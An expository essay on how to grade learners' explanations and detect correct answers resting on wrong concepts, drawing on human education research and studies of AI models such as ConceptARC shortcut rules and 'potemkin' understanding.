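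Graders can be more precise by splitting the reference answer into small parts, or facets, and checking each one. For example, one question asks students for their rule for deciding whether part of a plant is a fruit. The reference answer, that it is a fruit if it contains seeds, has four facets, one of which links "contains" with "seeds". For each facet, a grader records whether the student expressed it, contradicted it or did not address it.

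Grading by facets works well for a student who knows half the answer, but less well for one with a different rule. One sample answer is "My rule is has to be sweet". The grader marks the facet about seeds as unaddressed, as if the student had written nothing. But the student has stated a shortcut, and a teacher who reads it would know to bring in a cucumber, which has seeds but isn't sweet. If only the facet marks are kept, the teacher can't see the student's rule, which is the most useful part of the answer.

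Whether a missing detail should count against a learner depends on what the explanation is for. In *LLM-aided explanations of EDA synthesis errors*, Qiu, Tan and Pearce (2024) had three OpenAI models explain error messages from chip-design software to beginners. One of the researchers graded all 936 explanations. About 94% linked the error to the right concepts, but only 71% contained everything a beginner would need to understand and fix it. Which model did better depended on the criterion. On first attempts, GPT-4 got the concepts right 99% of the time and GPT-3.5 94%, but GPT-4's explanations were complete only 54% of the time, against 69% for GPT-3.5. These models are old now, but the problem of choosing a criterion remains. Getting the concepts right matters more when judging whether a model has a concept, while completeness matters more to someone trying to fix a circuit.

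### An example: three increasing numbers

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover it. They could propose other triples and he would say whether each one fitted. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 eventually found it.

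Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave 11 language models a similar task with various hidden rules. For up to 45 rounds, each model alternated between stating its best guess at the rule and proposing a new triple. It was told whether each triple fitted the rule but got no feedback on its guesses. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, graded each guess with only a yes or no. Its instructions were to ignore differences in phrasing but to answer no if the guess was broader or narrower than the true rule, or about a different kind of property. For each rule, it also had a short list of wordings to accept and near misses to reject. For example, if the true rule was "all even", "at least one number is even" got a no.

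Suppose the true rule is "three increasing numbers" and three learners, having seen only 2, 4, 6, state the rules "numbers going up by two", "three different numbers" and "all even". The strict judge rejects all three. A grader who gives partial credit might use a scale from 0 to 2, as in the spacewalk task or the HERO'S JOURNEY benchmark for AI models. Suppose a 2 means that the guess is the same as the true rule, and a 1 means that one implies the other, so the guess is only too narrow or too broad. Numbers going up by two are always increasing, and increasing numbers are always different, so the first two guesses get 1 point each. "All even" gets 0 because neither rule implies the other. The grader still needs some common sense, since "any three numbers" would also get a point.

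A grader could ignore the wording and measure how often each guess gives the same verdict as the true rule, which may seem more objective. Of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ordered triples of the numbers from 1 to 6, 20 are increasing.

| Stated rule | Strict judge | Partial credit | Triples it accepts | Increasing triples it accepts | Verdicts that match the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers going up by two | no | 1 | 2 | 2 of 20 | 198 of 216 (92%) |
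| Three different numbers | no | 1 | 120 | 20 of 20 | 116 of 216 (54%) |
| All even | no | 0 | 27 | 1 of 20 | 171 of 216 (79%) |

"Numbers going up by two" scores 92%, though it covers only 1, 3, 5 and 2, 4, 6 and misses the other 18 increasing triples. It scores this high because most triples aren't increasing and it rejects nearly all triples. A rule that rejected every triple would be right about 196 of the 216, or 91%. "All even" describes the wrong property but scores higher than "three different numbers" for the same reason.

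Even when the learners' rules stay the same, their scores also depend on which cases the tester includes and how the tester weights them. With the numbers from 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 6, "three different numbers" drops from 54% to 19%, since almost all triples then consist of different numbers. With the numbers from 1 to 6 but equal weight for increasing and non-increasing triples, "three different numbers" scores highest at 74%, followed by "going up by two" at 55% and "all even" at 46%. An overlap score is hard to interpret without also knowing the share of true instances that the rule accepts and the share of false ones that it rejects.

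Learners are more likely to discover that their rule is wrong if it is too broad than if it is too narrow. Someone who believes the rule is "going up by two" and tests only triples that go up by two will hear "yes" every time. But if the guess is "three different numbers", a random triple that fits it will get a "no" in 100 cases out of 120. Wason found that people who got the rule wrong at first had mostly proposed triples that fitted their guess, a habit known as confirmation bias. Later psychologists pointed out that this habit does no harm when the guess is too broad.

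Jhaveri and colleagues found the same habit in AI models. Under the basic instructions, all of them proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that didn't. Success rates ran from 6% for Qwen3-8B answering without step-by-step reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Prompts that encouraged the models to think of opposites, or to look for two complementary rules, raised the average success rate of models that reason before answering from 42% to 56%. A verdict of "too narrow" would help such a learner's teacher more than the strict judge's "no", because the teacher would know to show the learner an example outside its rule.

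### Agreement between graders

If two graders often give the same explanation different grades, at least one of them is grading something other than what the learner wrote. Researchers therefore have several people grade the same answers independently and compare the grades. The percentage of answers on which graders agree has the same weakness as the overlap score, because when nearly all answers deserve a "no", two graders can agree most of the time without reading carefully.

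Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected by chance if each grader gave "yes" and "no" at their usual rates without looking at the answers. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. By one common convention, a kappa above 0.81 is "almost perfect".

For example, Moharreri, Ha and Nehm tested EvoGrader on 1,100 answers to a question about orchids that was not among the ACORNS items. For the naive idea that using a trait makes it evolve, the program agreed with the human graders 97.4% of the time, but the humans had found the idea in only 47 answers. The error rates in the paper imply that the program found 29 of those 47 and also flagged 11 answers that didn't contain the idea. Chance agreement is 92.4%, so kappa is (0.974 − 0.924) / (1 − 0.924), or about 0.65. A program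 that marked the idea absent from every answer would have agreed with the humans 95.7% of the time and had a kappa of 0.

The same formula fixes part of the problem with the number triples. If we treat each stated rule and the true rule as two graders, kappa is 0.17 for "going up by two", 0.15 for "three different numbers" and −0.07 for "all even". Both near misses now score higher than the irrelevant rule, which agrees with the true rule slightly less often than expected by chance.

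For scales with more than two grades, researchers often use weighted kappa. In quadratic weighted kappa, the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the distance between the two grades, so a 0 against a 2 carries four times the penalty of a 0 against a 1.

High agreement shows that graders apply a scheme in the same way, but they could all be measuring the wrong thing. The astronomy graders had kappas between 0.83 and 0.93. *An Investigation into the Correlations between Students' Written Responses to Lecture-Tutorial Questions* compared each student's combined score with their improvement on a standard multiple-choice test about light and spectra, and with their results on related exam questions. In three successive years, the grades accounted for only 0% to 4.7% of the variation in these results.

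This surprising result doesn't show that the rubric was useless. Very few students were consistently good or consistently bad at explaining, which makes any correlation harder to detect. They wrote their answers during a paired class activity, so some of the reasoning may have been a partner's. They also knew that their answers wouldn't be graded. They had until the exam to learn what they had got wrong, and many evidently did, since their average improvement was among the best in the country. The researchers suspect that the students learned mainly from talking to each other and that the written answers didn't capture this. The rubric was also judged against multiple-choice tests, which can have false positives too.

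A grade also depends on which explanation the learner happens to give. For each of 100 rules stated by Qwen3-8B, Jhaveri and colleagues had the model state its rule ten more times from the same point in the conversation. On average, 82% of the new statements agreed with the original, so even a perfectly reliable grader would give this model different marks on different occasions.

### AI graders

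Human grading is slow. The two people who scored EvoGrader's training answers took about four minutes per answer, and 685 hours in all. Many researchers now use a language model to grade, but how well this works depends a great deal on the task.

AI graders do best when the answers are short and the criteria are explicit. One of the researchers checked 200 of the strict judge's verdicts on number rules and found 198 correct. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), several models graded 1,200 exam answers, and the best, a version of Gemini, reached a weighted kappa of 0.886 with the human consensus. A structured rubric improved every model's agreement with people, and agreement was highest on questions at the lowest of four levels of cognitive difficulty.

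Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models on yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a chatbot's reply was harmful or matched a reference answer. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96 against one person's labels. F1 combines the share of a model's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Most results got slightly worse when a model reviewed its own verdict, so a second pass by the same model can't replace a human check.

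Agreement is lower when the criteria leave more to judgment. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), people and a language model rated the quality of feedback to students. The human raters agreed with each other about 80% of the time, and with the model about 70% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the human raters, who had held sessions to work out how to apply the rubric, while the model was given only the rubric.

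The least encouraging results come from children's writing. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 results from studies in which language models scored schoolchildren's answers to the same ten questions. The models agreed with human graders less on reading questions, where a grader has to work out what the child meant, than on science questions, where matching key terms helps more. GPT-type models did worse on average than an older type that reads a whole text in both directions. Most of this evidence predates the current generation of models, and Hardy advises readers to trust the direction of the effects but not their size.

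Hardy found that agreement among human graders on a question didn't predict how well AI models would grade it. Some of the questions that people found easiest to score were among the hardest for the models. People tend to disagree when the rubric is vague, whereas a model may misgrade an answer because of a child's spelling. So checking only the answers that look difficult to a person isn't enough to verify an AI grader's work.

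### Right answers in weak language

Someone who understands why the astronauts can't hear each other may still word the explanation poorly, especially in a second language. Feser and Tschisgale examined whether AI graders give such students lower scores because of their wording. They had 116 explanations of the spacewalk, averaging 35 words each. Besides the 0-to-2 score for consistency, the expert had scored each explanation's language from 0 to 4, considering vocabulary and sentence structure but not spelling or punctuation. A second expert graded about a third of the explanations and agreed closely with the first on both scores.

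The researchers then compared the expert's consistency scores with those from 11 AI graders. Nine were smaller programs trained on explanations the expert had already scored. The other two, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025, followed written instructions and graded every explanation ten times. The AI graders matched the expert between 67% and 78% of the time. GPT-4.1 was the harshest, scoring 23% of the explanations too low and only 4.5% too high.

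All 11 graders were more likely to score an explanation too low if its language was weaker. For each point lost on the language scale, the odds of an underestimate, relative to agreement with the expert, were 1.3 to 3.9 times as high. For example, if the ratio is 2 and a well-written explanation has odds of 1 to 8 of being underrated, an equally sound explanation with a language score two points lower has odds of 4 to 8. Only two graders tended to overrate well-written explanations, and both used a text-processing model specialised in science education.

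The researchers adjusted this comparison for the expert's consistency score because students who write well also tend to understand more physics, and because an explanation that deserves a 0 can't be scored too low and one that deserves a 2 can't be scored too high. The effect was statistically significant for only five of the 11 graders. Since they all graded the same 116 explanations, their agreement on the direction of the effect is weaker evidence than 11 separate studies would be. A stronger test would be to rewrite one explanation in better and worse language without changing the physics, and compare the scores.

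Feser and Tschisgale cite earlier research suggesting that teachers have the same bias, so sending doubtful cases to a teacher may not remove it. They propose a program that flags badly written explanations and reminds the teacher to judge only the physics. Until something like that works, a low grade for a badly written explanation is weak evidence that the student lacks the concept.

### Answers the grader did not expect

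A learner who has seen only 2, 4, 6 and says "all even" has made no mistake in reasoning, because the rule fits everything they have seen. The strict judge is right to answer "no" about the intended concept, but gives the same answer for a learner whose rule doesn't fit the example. Beger and colleagues separate these cases by sorting the rules that models state in grid puzzles as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or incorrect.

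Most grading schemes have only one reference answer, so they have no place for the middle category. The organisers of the 2013 competition removed questions with several unrelated right answers because these didn't suit their way of comparing texts. According to *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), automatic graders that predate language models often struggled with valid alternative explanations. People can misjudge valid alternatives too. When Biskupski and Kleber reviewed the reasons GPT-4o and another strong model gave for their verdicts, they rated up to 98% as high-quality. The few they rated insufficient arose because the models interpreted the task differently from the human annotator, and weren't necessarily wrong. A mistake in the reference answer can also cause a low mark.

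A computer can grade explanations of rules as simple as those about number triples. Jhaveri and colleagues had a language model turn each stated rule into a short Python function, then used the function to check whether a proposed triple fitted the model's own guess. In a human check, 197 of 200 of these verdicts were right. A grader could run the same function on every example that the learner has seen. "All even" passes on 2, 4, 6, but if the learner then hears that 1, 2, 3 also fits and still says "all even", the explanation is incorrect by any standard. Nobody knows how to write such a function for a concept like "fair", so the grader has to judge the words instead.

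## How often do correct answers rest on the wrong concept?

If graders classify unexpected but workable rules separately, they can count how many correct answers come with such a rule. Beger and colleagues did this for AI models and people in a study of coloured-grid puzzles, first posted in October 2025. They used ConceptARC, which has 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten tasks, and each task has three test grids.

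ConceptARC is an easier benchmark related to ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 as a test of humanlike general reasoning. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored up to 88% on a set of ARC puzzles, and Chollet called the result a breakthrough. Evaluations on ARC nearly always check only whether the output grids are correct, so a high score doesn't show which concepts the model used.

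### One puzzle, four rules

Three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) had to work out each puzzle's rule from a few demonstrations, state it and apply it to a new grid. The models saw the puzzles either as images or as text in which a digit from 0 to 9 stood for each colour. In the main comparison, they could write and run Python code. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which people recruited online saw the puzzles as images and drew their answers in an editor.

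In the puzzle about the top and bottom objects, a participant wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions, and both answers counted as "correct-intended". Gemini's rule, which sorted the shapes by size and colour code, fits the demonstrations but isn't the intended one, so it counted as "correct-unintended". o3's rule, to delete every object of the smallest size, doesn't fit all the demonstrations and counted as "incorrect". In the puzzle about the colour in the middle of a row, o3's rule was the intended one, while Claude's and Gemini's relied on much the same shortcut with rare colour codes.

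### Right grids and the rules behind them

With text, o3 got 76% of the grids right, slightly more than people's 73%. But o3 and Gemini each gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of the grids they got right, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Beger and colleagues report for text puzzles. Each cell gives the number of correct grids out of the puzzles for which the model stated that kind of rule.

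| Stated rule | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 of 275 (96%) | 210 of 221 (95%) | 212 of 276 (77%) |
| Unintended, but fits the demonstrations | 76 of 137 (55%) | 57 of 105 (54%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |
| Doesn't fit the demonstrations | 23 of 65 (35%) | 23 of 147 (16%) | 24 of 102 (24%) |
| Unclear or missing | 0 of 3 | 0 of 7 | 3 of 32 |
| All puzzles | 363 of 480 (76%) | 290 of 480 (60%) | 264 of 480 (55%) |

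o3 and Claude stated the intended rule almost equally often, although o3's accuracy was 21 points higher. About half of o3's lead came from unintended rules that happened to give the right grid. The other half came from carrying out intended rules more reliably, and part of that was only formatting, since Claude would have gained about 20 grids if the graders had accepted answers laid out in other ways. Someone comparing the two models by accuracy would conclude that o3 had grasped many more of the concepts, and the stated rules don't support that.

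For o3 and Gemini, unintended rules gave the right grid only a little more than half the time, compared with about 95% for intended rules. Testing on a single new grid would therefore catch nearly half of these shortcuts.

All this assumes that the model used the rule it stated. When the team compared rules with grids, the two matched in 92% to 98% of text puzzles, depending on the model. A match on a correct grid is weak evidence that the model used its stated rule, because the intended rule would have produced the same grid. Matches on wrong grids are better evidence. o3 stated an unintended rule for 61 of its wrong grids, and since its rules and grids matched 98% of the time, most of those 61 grids must be the ones its stated rules produce.

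Letting o3 think for longer did not stop it from giving correct answers with the wrong rules. Beger and colleagues tested it on the text puzzles at low and medium effort, with and without Python. In all four settings, between 27% and 33% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule.

### What the shortcuts look like

Many unintended rules rely on the digits that stand for colours. In one puzzle about "above and below", the solver should notice that some cells of a second colour are out of place. In both demonstrations that colour happened to have the higher number, so o3 wrote a rule about the largest colour code, which would fail if the colours were numbered differently.

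Other shortcuts would still work if the numbering changed. One puzzle is about the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, which tends to be the colour of the shape that the others cover. This rule works on the demonstrations and would also work on the task's other test grids, so adding those grids would not have exposed the shortcut. But anyone who reads the rule can see that it would fail on a stack with a sparse shape on top.

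Some puzzles have only a few plausible answers. In one about "horizontal and vertical", the new line could go along the top or down the right-hand side. o3 missed the connection with the direction of the shapes and instead used a rule about whether a cyan cell was already present. With two options, a rule like that will be right about half the time.

It isn't always clear whether a rule is a shortcut or an unusual route to the right concept. For a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touched a region of empty cells that reached the edge of the grid. The team classed this as unintended because it works with neighbouring cells instead of whole objects. Still, having a clear path to the edge is close to what "outside" means. The rule would wrongly leave the centre of a solid three-by-three block in place, but it is much closer to the concept of "outside"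 than a colour code is to the concept of "above".

Shortcuts were most common where the models were weak. About 30% of the text rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended, but the figure was 71% for puzzles about stacks of shapes and 52% for those about cleaning up stray cells. At least one person stated the intended rule for 476 of the 480 puzzles, which suggests that the designers had not simply chosen obscure rules.

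### How firm is the comparison with people?

The human figure of 7% is less certain than the figures for the models. The earlier study collected people's rules only when their grids were right, so the rules behind the wrong grids are unknown. About 19% of the rules it did collect were missing, unclear or otherwise unclassifiable. Leaving those out raises the human figure to about 9%. If all of those answers had relied on shortcuts, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is unlikely, but the true gap between people and o3 could be much smaller than these figures suggest.

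People also saw pictures, while the models in this comparison read digits. A person given a table of digits might start sorting them too. Beger and colleagues did not test this, and say they are questioning the common inference that high scores on the text puzzles show humanlike concepts. Their results with images provide a partial check. When o3 saw images, 30% of its 140 correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, so pictures alone did not bring it near the human figure. But a model may state a rule that looks like a shortcut because it misread the picture.

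The labels also depend on judgment. One member of the team classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the group discussed any doubtful cases. To check the labels, four annotators independently classified 192 rules. On average, two annotators agreed on 85% of them, with a kappa of 0.70. This agreement is high enough to establish that the models used many shortcuts, but too low to give much weight to a difference of a few percentage points between two models.

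The models' rules also varied from one attempt to the next. The team ran each model three times on 48 of the text puzzles, without Python. Overall rates were stable, but the models gave the same class of rule all three times on only 54% to 56% of the puzzles. Some of this variation may come from inconsistent labelling. Even so, one stated rule doesn't show that Gemini "has" the sort-by-size rule for the puzzle about top and bottom objects, because it might state the intended rule on another attempt. The 27% is a rate across many puzzles and is weak evidence of what a model will do on any one of them.

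### When accuracy is too pessimistic

With images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but their ability to state the intended rule fell less. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles and got 29.2% of the grids right. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%, and for Claude 14.4% and 6.9%. The team found perception errors in 49% of o3's image puzzles and 77% of Gemini's. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the rules on text but understated it on images, and someone who saw only the scores could not have told whether they were too high or too low.

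These results are for models from 2025. Beger and colleagues did not classify the rules of any later model, but they did run a small accuracy test on GPT-5.2, using ARC and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They replaced the ten digits with ten symbols such as "!" and "&", which does not change the puzzles themselves. Over two runs, accuracy on ARC was 77% and 81% with digits and 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. The team suspects that training on ARC puzzles has tied the model to the usual digits, and that it may be using numerical shortcuts. A grid of punctuation marks may also be harder for the model to read. Most of its correct answers on ARC survived the change, so rules that depend on the order of the digits can't explain all of them.

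### The right flower with the wrong petals

A learner can also give a reason that misdescribes the object. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) tested four AI models on pictures of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. They gave each model one or five labelled pictures from each of two to four classes, then asked it to classify a new picture and, in most conditions, explain its choice. The models named the right class 92.6% of the time. But in preliminary experiments, the researchers saw a model identify a flower's species correctly while misreporting how many petals were visible. They don't report how often this happened.

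This kind of error is weaker evidence of a wrong concept than a stated shortcut is. The model may have recognised the flower by its colour and shape, as a botanist might, and added the petal count because explanations of flowers usually include one. To find out whether the count mattered, a tester would have to change the number of petals in the picture and see whether the answer changed.

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 score each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, and checked its scores against those of three researchers on 192 cases. Accuracy was most consistently related to whether the explanation named features that set the chosen class apart from the others, but the correlation was moderate at best, between 0.30 and 0.35 in most formats. The absence of false claims about the picture did not reliably predict whether the class was right.

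Accuracy fell from 93.8% when the models gave no explanation to 90.1% when they had to explain themselves in formal logic, which is the finding the study's title refers to. Most of this drop came from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which went from 95.1% to 83.0%. The other three lost less than one percentage point on average. Explaining in plain language barely lowered the four models' accuracy.

### False positives in physics

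Physics teachers had this problem long before AI researchers did. The Force Concept Inventory is a multiple-choice test of Newtonian mechanics that more than ten thousand students had taken by 1995. In *Interpreting the Force Concept Inventory*, Hestenes and Halloun (1995) estimated how often its questions mislead. They judged that students who think in Newtonian terms would miss fewer than 10% of the questions, based on such students' answers and interviews with them. They thought testing physics professors to confirm this would be overkill.

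Right answers for non-Newtonian reasons are harder to prevent, because each question has five options and a blind guess is right one time in five. To limit them, the test uses wrong options drawn from interviews with students, which appeal to anyone who shares the usual misconceptions. It also covers each aspect of force with several questions in different settings, so a miss on one may offset a lucky answer to another.

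Hestenes and Halloun conclude that a wrong answer to one question is much more informative than a right one. The grid puzzles show the same asymmetry. o3 stated the intended rule on 57% of the text puzzles. The share was only modestly higher, at 73%, when its grid was right, but it was just 9% when its grid was wrong. For the physics test, Hestenes and Halloun rely on the total score and treat 85% as the mark of a confirmed Newtonian thinker. In their experience, students who score below 60% have fragmented and often contradictory ideas about force.

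Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller had found that students' answers to supposedly related questions were only weakly correlated, and doubted that the test measured a single concept of force. Hestenes and Halloun replied that most of the students in that data were not Newtonian thinkers, so false positives had hidden any pattern. Their defense of the test implies that in an ordinary class, many right answers to individual questions come from students who don't have the concept.

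Hull, Yasuda and colleagues later tried to measure how many correct answers on the Force Concept Inventory (FCI) rest on wrong reasoning. In *Towards quantification of the FCI's validity*, they gave 500 Japanese university students a version of the test with subquestions on four of its 30 questions, to check the thinking behind the answers. They estimate that a true score can be less than half of the raw score, but for the 26 questions without subquestions, they extrapolated from question 5 alone. *Analyzing false positives of four questions in the Force Concept Inventory* (Yasuda, Mae and colleagues, 2018) describes the other three questions with subquestions as ones for which clearly erroneous reasoning had already been found.

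### Asking students for the reason

Interviewing every student would show how often correct answers rest on the wrong concept, but it takes far too long. Two-tier tests, in which students pick an answer and then a reason, are a quicker substitute. The wrong reasons offered usually come from earlier interviews and written answers. Some tests add a third tier, in which students say whether they are sure.

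Kirbulut and Geban (2014), in *Using Three-Tier Diagnostic Test to Assess Students’ Misconceptions of States of Matter*, developed a 19-question test of this kind for Turkish tenth-graders. The first question asks what happens to the volume of an elastic balloon attached to a closed flask of air when the air cools from 40°C to 5°C. The correct answer is that it decreases. Some students get this right because they think air particles shrink in the cold. Others think the pressure of a gas in a closed container always falls as it cools, although here the balloon can shrink and keep the pressure roughly constant.

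On an average question, 10.7% of the 195 students in the pilot study were sure of themselves, had the right answer and chose a wrong reason. In the main study, with 102 students, the figure was 8.9%. These are shares of all students, so they look smaller than they would as shares of right answers. The pilot students were sure and fully correct on 24% of the questions, and the main group on 42%. Among confident right answers, then, about 31% in the pilot and 18% in the main study came with a wrong reason:

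10.7 / (10.7 + 24.1) ≈ 0.31 and 8.9 / (8.9 + 41.9) ≈ 0.18

These students are in the same range as the AI models on ConceptARC, and well above the 7% to 9% for people on the same puzzles. ConceptARC's designers meant its puzzles to be easy for people, but many people find gas pressure hard. So the low human rate on ConceptARC may be due more to its easy concepts than to a general human tendency to use the intended concept.

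The rate also depends heavily on who takes the test. On question 5, the worst in the pilot, 54.9% of students were confidently right for a wrong reason. Kirbulut and Geban looked for a flaw in the question, found none and kept it. In the main study, the figure for the same question was 10.1%. A teacher can't use a published rate to judge how far to trust a right answer to question 5, because that depends on how common the misconception is in the class.

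Wrong answers with right reasons were rarer, at about 4% in both studies, consistent with what Hestenes and Halloun expected. The exception was a pilot question about water droplets forming on a cold bottle, at 24.1%. Most of these students answered that hot air condenses, when the correct answer was that water vapour in the air condenses. Kirbulut and Geban attributed this to carelessness, but the students might have confused air with water vapour, in which case their correct answers to the reason question were misleading.

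### Are reasons harder than answers?

A teacher can give one point for the answer and one for the reason, or give credit only when both are right. With separate points, a student gets credit for choosing a correct reason even when it doesn't support their answer. Joint credit avoids this and seems natural when the right reason is harder to choose than the right answer, which isn't always the case.

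The Rasch model is a standard way to compare the difficulty of questions. It places students and questions on one scale, so that a student of ability a answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

In Korea and Singapore, 2,382 secondary students took a two-tier optics test. Every reason was harder to get right than the answer it went with. The average difficulty was −0.61 for answers and −0.02 for reasons, on a scale where 0 is average student ability. A student of average ability would therefore get about 65% of the answers and 50% of the reasons right.

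That pattern did not appear when 582 American undergraduates took a two-tier test of scientific reasoning. Reasons were slightly harder than answers for questions about combinations, but easier for questions about proportions. For proportions, the answers had a difficulty of 0.57 and the reasons −0.40, so an average student would get only 36% of the answers right but 60% of the reasons. Many students could evidently recognise the correct reason but not work out the answer. Another reading is possible because the analysis sets average ability to 0 separately for each group of questions, so a lower difficulty may mean either that the questions are easy or that the students are good at that kind of question.

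Students who did well on the answers for a topic usually did well on the reasons too. In the reasoning test, the correlation between the two abilities was 0.99 for questions about controlling variables. The second tier, which asks for the reason, may therefore add very little to a ranking of students, but it is useful for showing which wrong reason a student picks.

### Picking a reason that fits

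The second tier of a two-tier test is also a multiple-choice question, so it can produce false positives too. Gurel and colleagues describe a study in which Phyllis Griffard and James Wandersee had six college students think aloud while taking a two-tier test on photosynthesis. Students could choose a reason because it followed logically from their answer, even if it wasn't why they had chosen that answer. It was also unclear whether some mistakes came from misconceptions or from the wording of the test. Six students are too few to estimate how common these problems are, but the study shows that choosing the correct answer and reason doesn't guarantee correct reasoning.

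Other critics point out that a list of reasons gives students clues that an open question would not, and that they may choose a reason because part of it is true. The ConceptARC study avoids both problems because solvers had to write their own rules. Some test designers have added a blank line to the second tier for students whose reason isn't on the list.

A two-tier test can't distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge, or a student who has never studied gases from one with a firm misconception. Asking students how confident they are, and counting only the answers they are sure of, removes many of these cases. In the chemistry pilot, 39% of the students were unsure on an average question. But a single confidence question for both tiers is ambiguous when a student is sure of the answer but not the reason, so a few tests have four tiers, with a confidence question after each choice. These tests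 take longer, and the first answer can still influence the choice of reason. Of the 273 studies of science misconceptions that Gurel and colleagues reviewed, 53% used interviews, in which the researcher can ask students what they meant, while 9% used two-tier tests and 1% used four-tier tests.

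## Can a learner explain a concept correctly and still fail to use it?

In the chemistry tests, students rarely gave a wrong answer with the right reason. AI models from 2024 and early 2025 did something similar much more often. Mancoridis and colleagues give an example from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line of a short poem. The first line ended in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o chose "soft". It correctly answered "no" when asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft".

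"Soft" sounds closer to "frost" and "lost", so the neighbouring lines may have led the model to choose the wrong sound. Still, it's hard to imagine a person making this choice if they know what ABAB means and can hear that the two words don't rhyme.

### Defining 32 concepts, then using them

To find out how common such failures are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 game theory concepts and 11 psychological biases. Each model first defined every concept, and the researchers themselves marked the definitions. To get credit for "Shakespearean sonnet", for example, a model had to give the full rhyme scheme and mention iambic pentameter. The models got 94.2% of the 224 definitions right.

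The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. In the classification task, they judged whether something was an instance of the concept. The literary examples included recent competition poems, which the models couldn't have seen in training, and the examples of biases came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In the generation task, the models produced an example that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, they changed an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one, such as by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

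The potemkin rate measures how often a model failed at these tasks with concepts it had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. (The conference version of the paper prints 0.44 for classification, but the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.)

These three numbers aren't on the same scale. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, and Mancoridis and colleagues wanted guessing to score 1, so they doubled the error rate for classification:

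potemkin rate for classification = 2 × share of wrong answers

A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong. The rates for generation and editing are ordinary error rates, so 40% of those attempts failed.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that doubling the error rates makes them bigger and harder to interpret. The complaint is fair, since a reader who sees 0.55 may think that the models got most of the classifications wrong. But the scale has a purpose, because an error rate of 27.5% is poor on questions where random guessing would give 50%. The post also wrongly halves the rates for generation and editing, which the researchers had never doubled.

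The table below gives plain error rates by subject, calculated as simple averages of the seven models' published rates.

| | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at classifying examples from game theory and worst at generating them, while the reverse was true for psychological biases. So the gap between explaining a concept and using it varied with the subject and the task. The overall rate for editing mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

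Because nearly all the definitions were correct, a correct definition is only weak evidence that a model can use the concept. Suppose a model has acquired half of the concepts. Even if it defines all of those correctly, it must define at least 88% of the others correctly to reach 94.2% overall. A correct definition then raises the chance that the model has acquired the concept from 50% to at most 53%. This increase is about the same as in the unfavourable case described earlier, where 70% of the learners with a shortcut could explain the concept well.

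### Does a model accept its own examples?

Marking by hand is slow, so Mancoridis and colleagues also developed two automated measures. They applied these to the original seven models and to OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini.

The researchers had each model write five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, they showed the model each of these and asked whether it was an instance of the concept. A model might give "time" and "mine" as an example of a slant rhyme, or near rhyme, and then answer that they are not one. What the researchers call the incoherence score is the share of such mismatches, doubled so that random guessing scores 1.

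The overall score was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. Two models, GPT-4o (0.64) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.61), produced most of the contradictions. The other seven averaged 0.11, which means they contradicted themselves in between 5% and 6% of cases. On game theory, Claude contradicted itself slightly more than half the time, which is no better than guessing.

This test was meant to show whether models have concepts that are wrong but consistent, or conflicting versions of the same concept. A high score is good evidence of conflict, and it doesn't depend on anyone's labels. But it doesn't show whether the model went wrong in writing the example or in judging it. A low score is even less informative about understanding, because a model that always wrote haikus with lines of five, eight and five syllables, and always accepted them as correct, would score a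 perfect 0.

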